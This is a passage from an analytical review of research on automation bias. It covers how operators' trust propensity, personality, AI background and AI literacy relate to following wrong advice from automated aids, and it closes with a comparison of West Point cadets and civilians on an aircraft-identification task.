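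Four measures of personal characteristics and four main outcomes give 16 possible interactions, so one false positive would be unsurprising. Correcting only for the use of two spatial tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.025. The interactions for target detection (p = 0.030) and awareness (p = 0.028) would then narrowly miss significance.

The decline may be real, but it needs to be tested in a larger experiment. It would be premature to limit automation for spatially able operators because of it, although Wright and colleagues propose adapting the level of automation to the operator's skill. Their evidence that RoboLeader helps people with low orientation scores is somewhat stronger, because it fits the Army's earlier finding that reliable target cues brought people with lower spatial ability close to everyone else.

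### Gamers, pilots and agreement with automation

In the same experiment, the 13 frequent action gamers had better situation awareness than everyone else (F(1,28) = 4.523, p = 0.042), and this advantage did not vary significantly with RoboLeader's role. They also looked more often at the video from the unmanned aircraft and the ground robot, which other participants tended to neglect. Wright and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a more developed way of scanning a crowded display. Watching more cameras could help an operator catch an aid's mistakes by providing more independent evidence, but the experiment did not show that it did.

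Comparisons of gamers with pilots also measure skill. Chen, Barnes and Qu cite a 2010 US Air Force study by McKinley, McIntire and Funke that compared video-game players with pilots of manned aircraft. Frequent gamers did better than infrequent gamers on unmanned-aircraft tasks, and as well as experienced pilots on some of them. This is a good reason to consider gamers for jobs that require tracking and quick reactions. But pilots may also have learned to cross-check their instruments, a habit that gamers who match them at tracking may lack.

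Wright and colleagues cite work on scheduling several unmanned vehicles (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) as evidence that frequent gamers collaborate more with automated systems than infrequent gamers do. If so, gamers might be more exposed to an aid's errors, even though they have better awareness of the mission.

More collaboration doesn't necessarily mean over-reliance, though. Like a high switching rate, it could mean that gamers accept more good plans, more bad ones, or both, and only accepting bad plans would be a commission error.

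## Do people who are inclined to trust machines over-rely on them?

People with a high trust propensity, who generally trust machines, usually say that they trust the aid they are using, but there is little evidence that they follow its wrong advice more often than other people do. In the closest military test, which included only 17 US Army aviators, trust propensity predicted how much the aviators said they trusted their automation but not how they used it. Some experiments suggest that people who expect the most of machines lose trust fastest when an aid fails. If so, their main error after a failure may be rejecting good advice.

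### From a general attitude to a wrong decision

Trust propensity is a general inclination to trust machines, while learned trust is an operator's opinion of a particular aid after working with it. Either attitude can differ from reliance, which is what the operator actually does.

A general inclination to trust machines could lead to over-reliance by making an operator less likely to check an aid's work. For example, an operator who likes machines might assume that a new identification aid is good and accept its first labels after a glance at the image. Because this operator rarely checks, they see few of the aid's mistakes and keep their good opinion of it. A colleague who is less inclined to trust machines might check the early labels, catch several mistakes and keep checking. A month later, both may feel that experience has proved them right.

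An inclination to trust machines does not always lead to over-reliance. An operator may distrust an aid but follow it because there is no time to check, or trust it but still check because the unit's drill requires it. Experience can also replace the initial attitude. Some earlier research found that a general disposition to trust affected how trustworthy people thought automation was before they used it, but not after extended use. If that holds for targeting crews, this disposition should matter most in the first days with a new system.

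In a thesis on simulated airport security, Drzakowski separated the decision to use an automatic screener from the decision to monitor it for errors. Among 253 students, how much they trusted and liked the screener affected both decisions. The decision to monitor matters more for automation bias, because operators who constantly use an accurate aid but still catch the mistakes they are able to check for are relying on it well.

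How much people rely on a system can vary greatly with their learned trust in it. In one experiment, doctors accepted 26% of an AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The experiment measured trust in one system during one task, so it doesn't show that people who trust machines in general would make the same mistakes.

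### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers measure these attitudes with short statements that people agree or disagree with, usually on a five-point scale.

| Questionnaire | What a high score suggests | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust machines | The person trusts machines by default | "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" |
| Original complacency-potential scale | The person has a favourable view of common automated devices | "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller" |
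| Revised complacency scale, workload part | The person wants automation to take over work | "Automation should be used to ease people's workload" |
| Revised complacency scale, monitoring part | The person sees little need to watch automation | "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" |
| Perfect automation schema, high expectations | The person expects automation to be nearly infallible | "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions" |
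| Perfect automation schema, all-or-nothing beliefs | The person thinks that one error means the system is broken | "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken" |

Complacency here means monitoring automation less than one should, and complacency potential is a person's general tendency to do so. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the original scale for measuring this tendency in 1993. Its questions are mostly about trust in familiar devices, some now obsolete, such as video recorders. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues thought these questions did not measure the tendency itself, so in their 2019 revision they asked about people's attention to automation when they are busy.

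Their data, from 475 online workers, support the change. The original scale's four parts had good internal consistency in a sample of 139, but in the new sample three of them scored below 0.4 out of a possible 1. The original scale's total score correlated at 0.54 with trust propensity but at only 0.05 with the new monitoring part. The original scale therefore measured people's trust in technology much better than their willingness to monitor it.

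The participants also said how often they would monitor automation in imaginary situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they had a lot to do. Their answers correlated at −0.38 with scores on the monitoring part and at −0.15 with trust propensity. Merritt and colleagues write that people with higher monitoring scores were less complacent, but the printed items suggest the opposite. A high score means someone sees little need to monitor, and the answers ran from "never" to "constantly", so the negative correlation probably means that high scorers said they would monitor less.

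On that reading, trust propensity accounts for about 2% of the variation in how much people expect to monitor automation, and the monitoring part for about 14%. Even the larger figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because asking people whether monitoring is worthwhile is close to asking how often they would monitor, and nobody in the experiment had any automation to monitor.

Some scales measure trust even more broadly. Pearson (2016) asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy when a human adviser and an automated tool disagreed. Students who scored higher on a trust questionnaire, which included the item "I believe in human goodness", reported more trust in both advisers. Such a score is a poor predictor of over-reliance on the tool, because a student who trusts both advisers still has to choose between them.

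### Evidence from X-ray screening

Much of the research uses simulated baggage screening, in which people search cluttered X-ray images for weapons while receiving automated advice. The task resembles an image analyst's work, although the participants are usually students.

Merritt and Ilgen (2008), in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, gave 255 students a task with an automated aid and let them decide when to use it. The students answered the same six trust questions before and after working with the aid. The two sets of answers related differently to other variables, which supports treating trust propensity and learned trust as separate. More extraverted students tended to have a higher trust propensity.

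Students' perceptions of the aid explained 52% of the variation in trust beyond what its actual characteristics explained. This means that students who used the same software formed different opinions of it and trusted it accordingly. The 52% is not the share due to trust propensity. Because the students rated both the aid and their trust in it, a generally good or bad impression of the aid could also have raised or lowered both ratings.

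Merritt and Ilgen concluded that knowing a person's extraversion and trust propensity improves predictions of whether that person will use an aid. This is some of the better evidence that trust propensity affects behaviour. However, measuring whether someone uses an aid, like measuring a switching rate, doesn't separate good reliance from bad.

People may also have attitudes to automation that they don't report. *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why* (Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues, 2013) used an Implicit Association Test to measure these, in which people sort words or pictures into categories by pressing keys. Someone who responds faster when "automation" shares a key with "good" than with "bad" gets a more favourable score. The participants also completed a trust-propensity questionnaire and then did X-ray screening with an aid whose errors varied in number and obviousness.

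Implicit attitudes and trust propensity did not correlate significantly with each other. When the aid's performance was hard to judge, people who scored higher on either measure trusted it more. Merritt and colleagues therefore suggest that people may be unable to report accurately why they trust an aid.

If so, a questionnaire could miss some of the people most inclined to trust a doubtful recommendation. But the main outcome was again a trust rating, so the experiment does not establish that implicit attitudes lead to commission errors. Scores on Implicit Association Tests also tend to be rather unstable, with correlations of around 0.5 when the same people take them twice, so an armed service would have trouble using one to judge individuals.

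Trusting too much may not be the most common error in this kind of task. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, found that when participants received advice from both software and what they believed was another person, many disregarded both.

### What happens after an aid makes a mistake?

People with a high trust propensity may excuse an aid's error as a rare exception and keep trusting it, or they may lose trust more sharply than others because an error shocks someone who expected none.

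An operator can lose more trust in an aid than a colleague does and still trust it more. Suppose two operators rate their trust in an aid out of 100. After the aid makes several errors in a day, the operator with the high trust propensity goes from 80 to 60, and the other goes from 50 to 45. The first operator has lost four times as much trust but still trusts the aid more, and may still accept more of its mistakes. The second prediction implies that a high trust propensity protects against over-reliance only if the operator who has it loses enough trust to end up trusting the aid less than the other does.

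Merritt and Ilgen found that students with a high propensity to trust machines ended up trusting a good aid more than other students did, but a poor aid less. Their higher initial trust left room for a larger drop, but that alone would not explain why they ended up trusting the poor aid less than the other students did.

*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) supports the idea that high expectations make people more responsive to changes in an aid's reliability. Its 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images with an aid whose reliability changed. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more strongly both when the aid improved and when it got worse. This difference disappeared when the researchers changed what participants believed caused the aid's errors, which suggests that the stronger response depended on how people explained the errors,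 and perhaps on blaming the aid for them.

These results concern trust ratings and estimates of reliability, so they do not show that people with high expectations made better decisions. The experiment has the same title and used the same 200 images as a thesis by Pop (2013), which had 176 participants. The two probably report overlapping data, so counting the thesis as a replication would be a mistake.

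The perfect automation schema, the belief that automation is nearly perfect, gives a more specific reason for a sharp loss of trust. Dzindolet and colleagues developed the idea in 2002, in research where people searched photographs for camouflaged soldiers. They found that people who held this belief lost more trust after the automation made errors. But the schema has two parts, which seem to have different effects. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015), Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues found that only one part, all-or-nothing beliefs, predicted a larger loss of trust after errors.

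High expectations of automation seem to predict how much people trust an aid overall. *Individual differences in human–machine trust* (Lyons and Guznov, 2019) reported two experiments with a simulated robot and a survey of F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of the aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. In all three studies, people with higher expectations of automation reported more trust, while all-or-nothing beliefs showed no such relationship with trust.

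An operator could therefore have high expectations of a system without believing that a single error makes it worthless. This operator would fit the first prediction, starting with a lot of trust and keeping most of it. An operator with strong all-or-nothing beliefs would be more likely to stop using a good aid after one visible failure. However, the questionnaire may not reliably distinguish these two kinds of operator. The latent correlation between its two parts was 0.05 and 0.38 in the two 2015 samples but 0.60 in the 2019 sample, and both parts had mediocre internal consistency.

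Newer work also suggests that most people may not hold the schema. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, gave people advice on simulated medical X-rays from an adviser described as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. People trusted the expert most and the AI second. Errors reduced trust in all three advisers, and people forgave the AI about as readily as they forgave the humans. This is evidence against a general belief that machines are nearly perfect, although some individuals may still hold it.

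All-or-nothing thinking might also lead people to distrust a whole group of machines because one failed. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research in which pilots' trust in one drone affected their trust in the rest of the swarm. Experienced pilots could still tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, so experience may limit this overreaction.

The conflicting findings make more sense if obvious errors and ambiguous ones have different effects. An aid that keeps making obvious errors disappoints people who expected it to be good. Research on implicit attitudes suggests that a favourable attitude can survive when the aid's performance is ambiguous. In the same research, however, people with both favourable implicit attitudes and high trust propensity still trusted the aid more than others did after obvious errors.

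Targeting crews may often be unable to tell whether an aid is right. If the aid labels a distant vehicle "hostile" and nobody later establishes what it was, the operator learns nothing about whether to trust the next label. Trust propensity could then matter for longer than it does in laboratory tasks where the aid's errors are clear. No experiment with military operators appears to have tested this.

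### Do personality traits add anything?

The standard model of personality has five traits: extraversion, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions), agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness or intellect. In *Individual Differences in Response to Automation*, Szalma and Taylor (2011) compared these traits with performance in a task with a clear military application. In a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle, 161 students watched either two or four displays for threats, with help from automation that was right either 75% or 95% of the time.

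More neurotic students did worse in some conditions and generally reported more workload and stress. They also agreed less often with the automation when it was right, which fits algorithm aversion better than automation bias. But the number of displays mattered more than anything else, and the effects of personality usually depended on the conditions. With five traits and many outcomes, some of those effects are probably due to chance.

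*Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2024) looked at how trust changed over time. In the study, 130 people completed questionnaires covering 28 personal characteristics, then did a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector. The researchers sorted participants into three groups by their patterns of trust. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust to the detector's performance, "oscillators" swung between trusting it more and trusting it less, and "disbelievers" trusted it little.

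The groups differed significantly in seven characteristics, including extraversion, neuroticism and high expectations of automation. Testing 28 characteristics at the usual 5% level would produce only one or two false positives on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of the detector, and they were the least likely to follow its recommendations blindly.

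This experiment comes closer than most to linking personality with automation bias, but the link is indirect. The groups differed in both traits and behaviour, which does not establish that a person's neuroticism score predicts how often they accept a wrong alert. Their caution may also have led disbelievers to reject correct alerts or spend longer on checks. An armed service would have little reason to recruit anxious operators based on this result, especially as neuroticism was associated with poorer performance in Szalma and Taylor's experiment.

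The two-hour drone simulation described earlier gives another reason for doubt, because the same five traits did not predict agreement with the aid there.

Several other studies measured attitudes rather than behaviour. Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, tested personality and the perfect automation schema as predictors of trust in an armed security robot, but their 316 participants only watched a two-minute video of it. Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025) found that students with a higher trust propensity thought ChatGPT more trustworthy. *Trust in AI Revisited* repeated the analysis with people in business. The final outcome in both AI studies was what participants intended to do, so neither shows whether anyone acted on a wrong answer.

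### What Army aviators said and what they did

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory recently compared trust propensity, learned trust and behaviour in the same people. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 Army aviators with an average of about 2,190 flight hours. The aviators completed a six-item trust-propensity questionnaire, then did four trials of about five minutes each, in which they tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications at the same time.

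Automation was available for all four jobs. Aviators could switch it on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. It was 70% accurate in two trials and 90% accurate in the other two, and the aviators rated their trust in it after each trial.

Trust propensity predicted aviators' trust ratings (p = 0.047). It did not significantly predict whether they switched the automation on themselves (p = 0.74), accepted a prompt (p = 0.72) or left it running for longer (p > 0.48). The trust ratings did not predict any of these behaviours either. Ranes and colleagues describe this as a gap between belief and behaviour.

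The task made much more difference than the aviator's inclination to trust machines. Aviators switched the automation on in 59 of 68 opportunities (87%) for managing resources, but in only 24 of 68 (35%) for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. An overloaded aviator who is fairly sceptical of automation may therefore use it more than a trusting colleague who is less busy.

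The evidence for a gap is weaker than it seems, because 17 people are too few to show that a relationship is absent. The link between trust propensity and the trust ratings is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.49, just above the 0.48 or so needed for significance in a sample of this size. A study this small would miss a true correlation of 0.3 between trust propensity and behaviour about four times in five. One p-value just below 0.05 and several well above it therefore do not establish that trust propensity predicts trust ratings better than it predicts behaviour.

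However, a civilian experiment with 40 people had a similar result. Participants used a public transport assistant in virtual reality, and their trust propensity predicted the trust they reported but not the behaviour the researchers used to measure trust. This sample is also small, but the agreement makes the gap between reported trust and behaviour somewhat more believable.

More fundamentally, Ranes and colleagues did not test over-reliance. They recorded how long their aviators used the automation, but not whether the aviators noticed and corrected its mistakes. Aviators scored about one point higher for each additional 10% of the time they used the automation, so leaving it on was probably sensible for most of them.

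Aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70% accurate as when it was 90% accurate. This could mean that their reliance was poorly calibrated, or that five minutes was too short to notice the difference. Ranes and colleagues do not report whether aviators with a high trust propensity responded differently to the less accurate version. Any conclusion about susceptibility would require this trait-by-aid interaction.

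In the same laboratory's next experiment, reported in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators and adjusted the trust measures for trust propensity. Measured trust still depended strongly on the situation, specifically whether aviators chose to hand over a job or the system took it from them (p = 0.002).

### How well does trust propensity predict following wrong advice?

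Trust propensity has a fairly consistent relationship with stated trust. The relationship appears in students, and it fits both F-16 pilots' high expectations of automation and the results from the small sample of Army aviators. Part of it comes from measuring both kinds of trust with questionnaires, since someone who says "I trust machines" on one form will probably say something similar about a particular machine on the next.

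None of these experiments reports a correlation between trust propensity and the share of wrong recommendations that military operators accepted when they could have checked them. The nearest results concern whether operators used an aid, left it running or belonged to a distrustful group, each of which could involve good or bad reliance.

If trust propensity affects decisions only through learned trust in the aid, its effect should be small. Suppose trust propensity correlates at 0.5 with trust in the aid, which in turn correlates at 0.3 with following wrong advice. The expected correlation between trust propensity and following wrong advice is then 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. An experiment would need roughly 350 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

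## Does knowing more about AI protect against automation bias?

There is little good evidence that general knowledge of AI protects people against automation bias. In the largest relevant experiment, by Horowitz and Kahn, people with a moderate background in AI were more likely to change their answers after an algorithm advised them than people with very little background or a great deal. But the differences were only a few percentage points, and it is hard to tell from the results whether the changes were mistakes. In newer research, people who claim more technical understanding of AI tend to overrate how well they do with its help.

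### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only urban adults. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

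Everyone began with five practice rounds, which had clear images, no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten rounds that followed, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and some features in the images were partly or completely hidden. The last five of these rounds were harder than the first five. After answering, participants received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer, except in one of the nine experimental conditions, where they received no advice and their first answer was final.

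In the other eight conditions, the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It was described as having either "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing", and its recommendation was either right or wrong.

The nine conditions appear to have been equally likely, so the advice must have been right about half the time, which is no better than chance when there are only two possible answers. Participants could find this out only by comparing the advice with what they could see.

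Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised this rate by only 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an algorithm and 1.6 points when it was a human.

### The AI background index

Participants answered questions about AI after the ten rounds, and Horowitz and Kahn combined the answers into an AI background index that runs from 0 to 1.

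| Part of the index | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1/5 | Two quiz questions about AI |
| Familiarity | 2/5 | Hearing about AI from friends or family, in the news or elsewhere |
| Experience | 2/5 | Programming, and using certain applications and regarding them as AI |

Knowledge has the smallest weight in the index because the quiz was so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both questions fully right. A person could score 0.8 on the index without getting anything right on the quiz, so it measures exposure to AI more than understanding of it.

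Horowitz and Kahn expected the index to have a curved relationship with reliance. They predicted that people who know almost nothing about AI would be wary of it and reject its advice. People who know a little would rely on it too much, because they think they understand AI but don't recognize its limits. People who know a lot would be better calibrated, since they can tell when an algorithm is useful and when to check it.

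The results followed this shape. The table gives the predicted rates of switching after advice from AI, with participants' other characteristics at their averages.

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |

These percentages come from the 2023 preprint. The abstract of Horowitz and Kahn's published article (*International Studies Quarterly*, March 2024) describes the same pattern but gives no rates. Kahn and colleagues cite the published article for the same index weights and the same count of 25 people.

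### Where is the peak, and how high is it?

The predicted rates come from a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of switching, or the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that a person switches and the chance that they don't. A person's index score, *x*, contributes 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*² to the log-odds. The first term raises switching as background increases, and the second lowers it by a growing amount. Switching peaks where the slope is zero, so 1.289 − (2 × 1.547*x*) = 0, which gives *x* ≈ 0.42.

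In the raw data, however, switching is highest at a score of about 0.2, close to the median (0.196) and the mean (0.224), and declines above about 0.31. For someone who scores 0.3, a little more background would go with the same amount of switching or less in the raw data, but with slightly more on the fitted curve.

The gap has several possible explanations. The regression adjusts for country, age, sex, education and other characteristics. It also forces the curve to be symmetrical around its peak in log-odds, and a few people with very high scores can shift such a curve. Finally, it uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 answers that followed AI advice, apparently because many participants did not answer the questions about politics or attitudes to AI. People with no opinion about AI probably tend to have little background in it, so the regression may exclude many people at the low end of the curve.

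The exact location of the peak matters less than it might seem, because the top of the curve is nearly flat. Starting from the preprint's 20% and applying the two coefficients gives these rates:

| Index score | Predicted switching rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.23 (the average participant) | 24% |
| 0.42 (the fitted peak) | 25% |
| 0.60 | 24% |
| 0.86 (the highest score in the summary statistics) | 19% |
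| 1.00 | 16% |

The preprint's figure of 16% for people with the most background therefore seems to be the predicted rate for a score of 1, which nobody had. At a score of 0.86, the predicted rate is about the same as for someone with no background.

The evidence for a decline after the peak is also thin. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so well under a quarter were beyond the fitted peak. A squared term can be statistically significant even if switching levels off without declining, and Horowitz and Kahn report no separate test of the decline. They may be right that experts switch less, but it would be risky to assume that a group with above-average scores is past the peak. The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues later tested averaged 0.41 on a reweighted version of the index, which would put them almost exactly at the peak.

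AI background also explains very little of the difference between people. In a linear model of switching after AI advice, all the predictors together accounted for about 1.5% of the variation. In the logistic model, moving from no AI background to the level where switching peaks raises the log-odds of switching by 0.27, compared with 0.34 for moving from the far left to the far right of the survey's political scale.

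Knowledge in the strict sense contributes little to the pattern. Of the three parts of the index, familiarity is by far the best predictor of switching, and the full index fits the data barely better than the quiz scores do. The curve therefore seems to mostly reflect whether people have heard of AI. Familiarity alone also looks less protective, since the people most familiar with AI switched slightly more than the least familiar (22% against 19%).

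### Were the changed answers mistakes?

People with a moderate AI background switched more often, but this could reflect good corrections as well as commission errors. The advice was right only about half the time, so rejecting all of it would have lost nothing on average. It is therefore misleading to call people with little AI background averse to algorithms just because they switched less.

Frequent switching did not lower scores much either. If one person changes 25 answers in 100 rounds and half the changes are corrections, their score stays the same. If another person changes 16 answers and 70% of the changes are corrections, their score rises by about six. The second person does better because they are better at choosing when to switch, which the curve does not measure.

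Many participants probably could not tell good advice from bad. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing, even though the images were clear and there was no time limit. By a standard calculation, luck accounts for about four fifths of the variation in their practice scores. Horowitz and Kahn used these scores to measure self-confidence, but someone who got four right may have been no better at the task than someone who got two.

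The best evidence that AI background helps is in the preprint's appendix, which examines how often participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one, or from right to wrong. Among participants who got fewer than three practice rounds right, the share of these switches that were corrections rose with AI background, from just over 50% to nearly 70%. Random switching would produce about 50%, so those with more background seem to have chosen better when to follow the advice.

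This finding deserves a follow-up, but it has several weaknesses. It leaves out the correct advice that people rejected, and few participants had high index scores. People with more AI background may also have been better at identifying aircraft, which could explain the result. Practice scores are too unreliable to rule this out. Participants' first answers in the later rounds would be a better check, because they gave those answers before seeing any advice.

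The regressions that produced the curve include only advice from AI. Running them on advice from the human analyst could provide another check, because knowing about AI should have little effect on how people treat advice from a person. If the same curve appeared, it would probably reflect how readily people take advice in general.

The study also did not randomly assign participants' AI background, and adjusting for age, sex and education removes only some of the other differences between people. For example, people who rushed through the survey might have claimed little familiarity with AI and kept their first answers because that took less effort, which would make them look averse to AI when they hadn't thought about it.

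The public survey also dates from 2022. Far more people have since heard about AI and used it, so a score that was average then may be low now. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison over time is fair because the average person still knows little about AI. They may be right, but their argument holds only if the curve depends on what people understand, and most of the index measures what they have heard and done.

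### Why did people who like AI switch less?

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people with more favourable views of AI would follow its advice more often, and they conclude that this happened. However, the coefficient for "normalized AI sentiment" is negative in all four logistic models that include AI background or one of its parts. It is −0.274 in the model with the full index (p about 0.09) and −0.349 in the one with familiarity (p about 0.03). It is not significant in the other two.

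The meaning of the negative sign depends on how the researchers scored the answers, which the preprint does not make clear for this variable. If a high score means hostility to AI, the sign supports their prediction. But a high score on the related trust measure probably means a favourable view, since the average is 16 out of 28 and most participants were positive about AI (62% agreed that it is exciting, for example). If sentiment is scored the same way, people who liked AI switched slightly less than others with the same background.

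This could happen even if trust makes people more willing to take advice. In the raw data, switching rises with trust and then falls, and a single straight-line term cannot capture both. Background and trust also tend to go together, so the model may attribute some of the effect of trust to background.

The effect is small in any case. If higher scores mean more favourable views of AI, moving from the most hostile view to the most favourable would lower the switching rate from 25% to about 20%, and a more typical difference between two people would change it by less than one percentage point. General attitudes may have mattered more for how people used information about the adviser. Participants with above-median trust in AI responded much more to the description of the algorithm's testing than those with less trust.

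### Is the curve a Dunning-Kruger effect?

Horowitz and Kahn describe the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something overrate their ability. *Knowing About Knowing* calls this a dual burden, because unskilled people do poorly and also lack the skill to recognize it.

Horowitz and Kahn explain their curve with the "beginner's bubble" of Sanchez and Dunning, in which people become overconfident after learning a little. The usual account does not quite fit the curve, since it would make the least knowledgeable people the most overconfident. The beginner's bubble is a reasonable explanation for a peak in the middle, but the experiment didn't measure how well participants thought they understood AI, so it cannot confirm that people near the peak were overconfident.

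Overconfidence could also make people rely on AI too much or too little. People who overrate their understanding of AI might accept a bad recommendation because they think they know what the algorithm can do, while those who overrate their ability to identify aircraft might reject a good one. Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who were more confident in their own identifications would change them less often. To test the Dunning-Kruger explanation, researchers would need to ask people how well they think they did on the AI quiz and see whether those who overrated themselves accepted more wrong advice.

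### Does AI literacy make people overconfident?

More recent studies measure AI literacy, which covers understanding how AI works, using it and judging its output. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people answer 20 logical-reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each question before answering. Afterwards they estimated their score and completed a 31-item AI-literacy questionnaire.

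They got 13.0 questions right on average, compared with 13.7 for ChatGPT alone and 9.5 for an earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI. They thought they had got 16.5 right.

People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by a larger margin. A second study repeated the experiment with 245 people using ChatGPT and 207 working without it. Participants were promised extra money for accurate estimates. The table gives the correlations between self-reported technical understanding and four other measures among ChatGPT users.

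| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimate of own score | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Actual score | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Average confidence in answers | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of confidence | −0.10 | −0.21 |

A person's confidence is accurate in this sense if they tend to be surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. An operator needs accurate confidence to decide which recommendations to check. In the second study, people with more technical understanding had less accurate confidence, but in the first study the relationship was not significant.

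The correlation with actual scores is the most relevant to automation bias, because ChatGPT got about six of the 20 questions wrong and people who could recognize its mistakes should have scored higher. People who reported more technical understanding did no better than others. This is only indirect evidence, because Fernandes and colleagues do not report how often people accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers or how well the same people would have done without it.

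The link between technical understanding and overconfidence appeared in both studies, but it is small. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation. In the first study, someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding would overestimate their score by about 0.8 more questions than the average person. The other two parts of AI literacy, critical appraisal and practical use, had weaker correlations with overestimation. Across the two studies, only one of these four correlations was significant.

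People who overrate themselves may not be the ones who know more about AI. The questionnaire asks people to rate their own understanding, so anyone who tends to rate themselves generously would report both high AI literacy and a high score on the test. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited knowledge may overestimate their expertise. A quiz with right and wrong answers would help separate knowledge from generous self-rating, provided it was easier than the one Horowitz and Kahn used.

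Using AI does not seem to have caused people's overconfidence. In the second study, people overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions with ChatGPT and by 3.9 without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which used a different task, found that 704 people underestimated their scores on a final test by between 0.5 and 0.9 points on average, with no significant differences between those who had used AI and those who had not.

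Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared when people used ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, weaker performers misjudged their scores more than stronger ones did, and a general tendency to overestimate didn't fully explain the difference. With ChatGPT, the researchers' model showed no effect beyond that tendency. This finding concerns reasoning skill, not knowledge of AI, so it doesn't contradict Horowitz and Kahn. The effect may have disappeared because people's scores became more alike. The researchers classed 59% of participants in the first study as relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and taking its answer, so people's scores partly reflected ChatGPT's ability.

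The earlier studies of students and radiologists also give little reason to think that AI literacy or previous use of AI tools protects people.

### General knowledge and knowledge of one aid

Knowing when a particular aid tends to be wrong might protect an operator better than general knowledge of AI. Suppose an identification aid often confuses two aircraft when their wing tips are hidden. An operator who knows this has a reason to look closely at those cases and can accept most of the aid's other answers. Knowing only how neural networks learn would not give the operator a reason to single out those cases. Neither the AI background index nor the literacy questionnaire measures knowledge of a particular aid's errors, so the weak results for both don't show whether it would help.

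Knowing more about AI might not be enough on its own, because operators also have to remember what they know while they are busy. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that automation bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" to make even obvious errors. Their case studies cover Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus airliners, and Army and Navy air defence.

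Researchers could compare the two kinds of knowledge by giving operators one quiz about AI in general and another about the faults of the aid they use. They would then count how often operators accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice when they had time to check it. Operators' scores without the aid would show whether those who did well on either quiz were simply better at the task.

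## Are military personnel less prone to automation bias than civilians?

Limited evidence suggests that some military personnel are less prone to automation bias than civilians, at least when an AI gives a wrong answer that they could check. In what appears to be the only direct comparison, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education. But the cadets were also much better at the task, and they changed fewer answers after advice from a human too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that cadets resist a machine's mistakes better than equally skilled civilians, or that military training caused the difference.

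### Cadets and civilians identify the same aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take a survey, and 236 completed it for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the 2022 nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

The cadets did the same aircraft-identification task the civilians had done. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the five easier rounds of the ten, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. They counted an error whenever someone switched to the AI's wrong answer.

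| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background index | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Answers changed after any advice | 14% | 23% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Adjusted error rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

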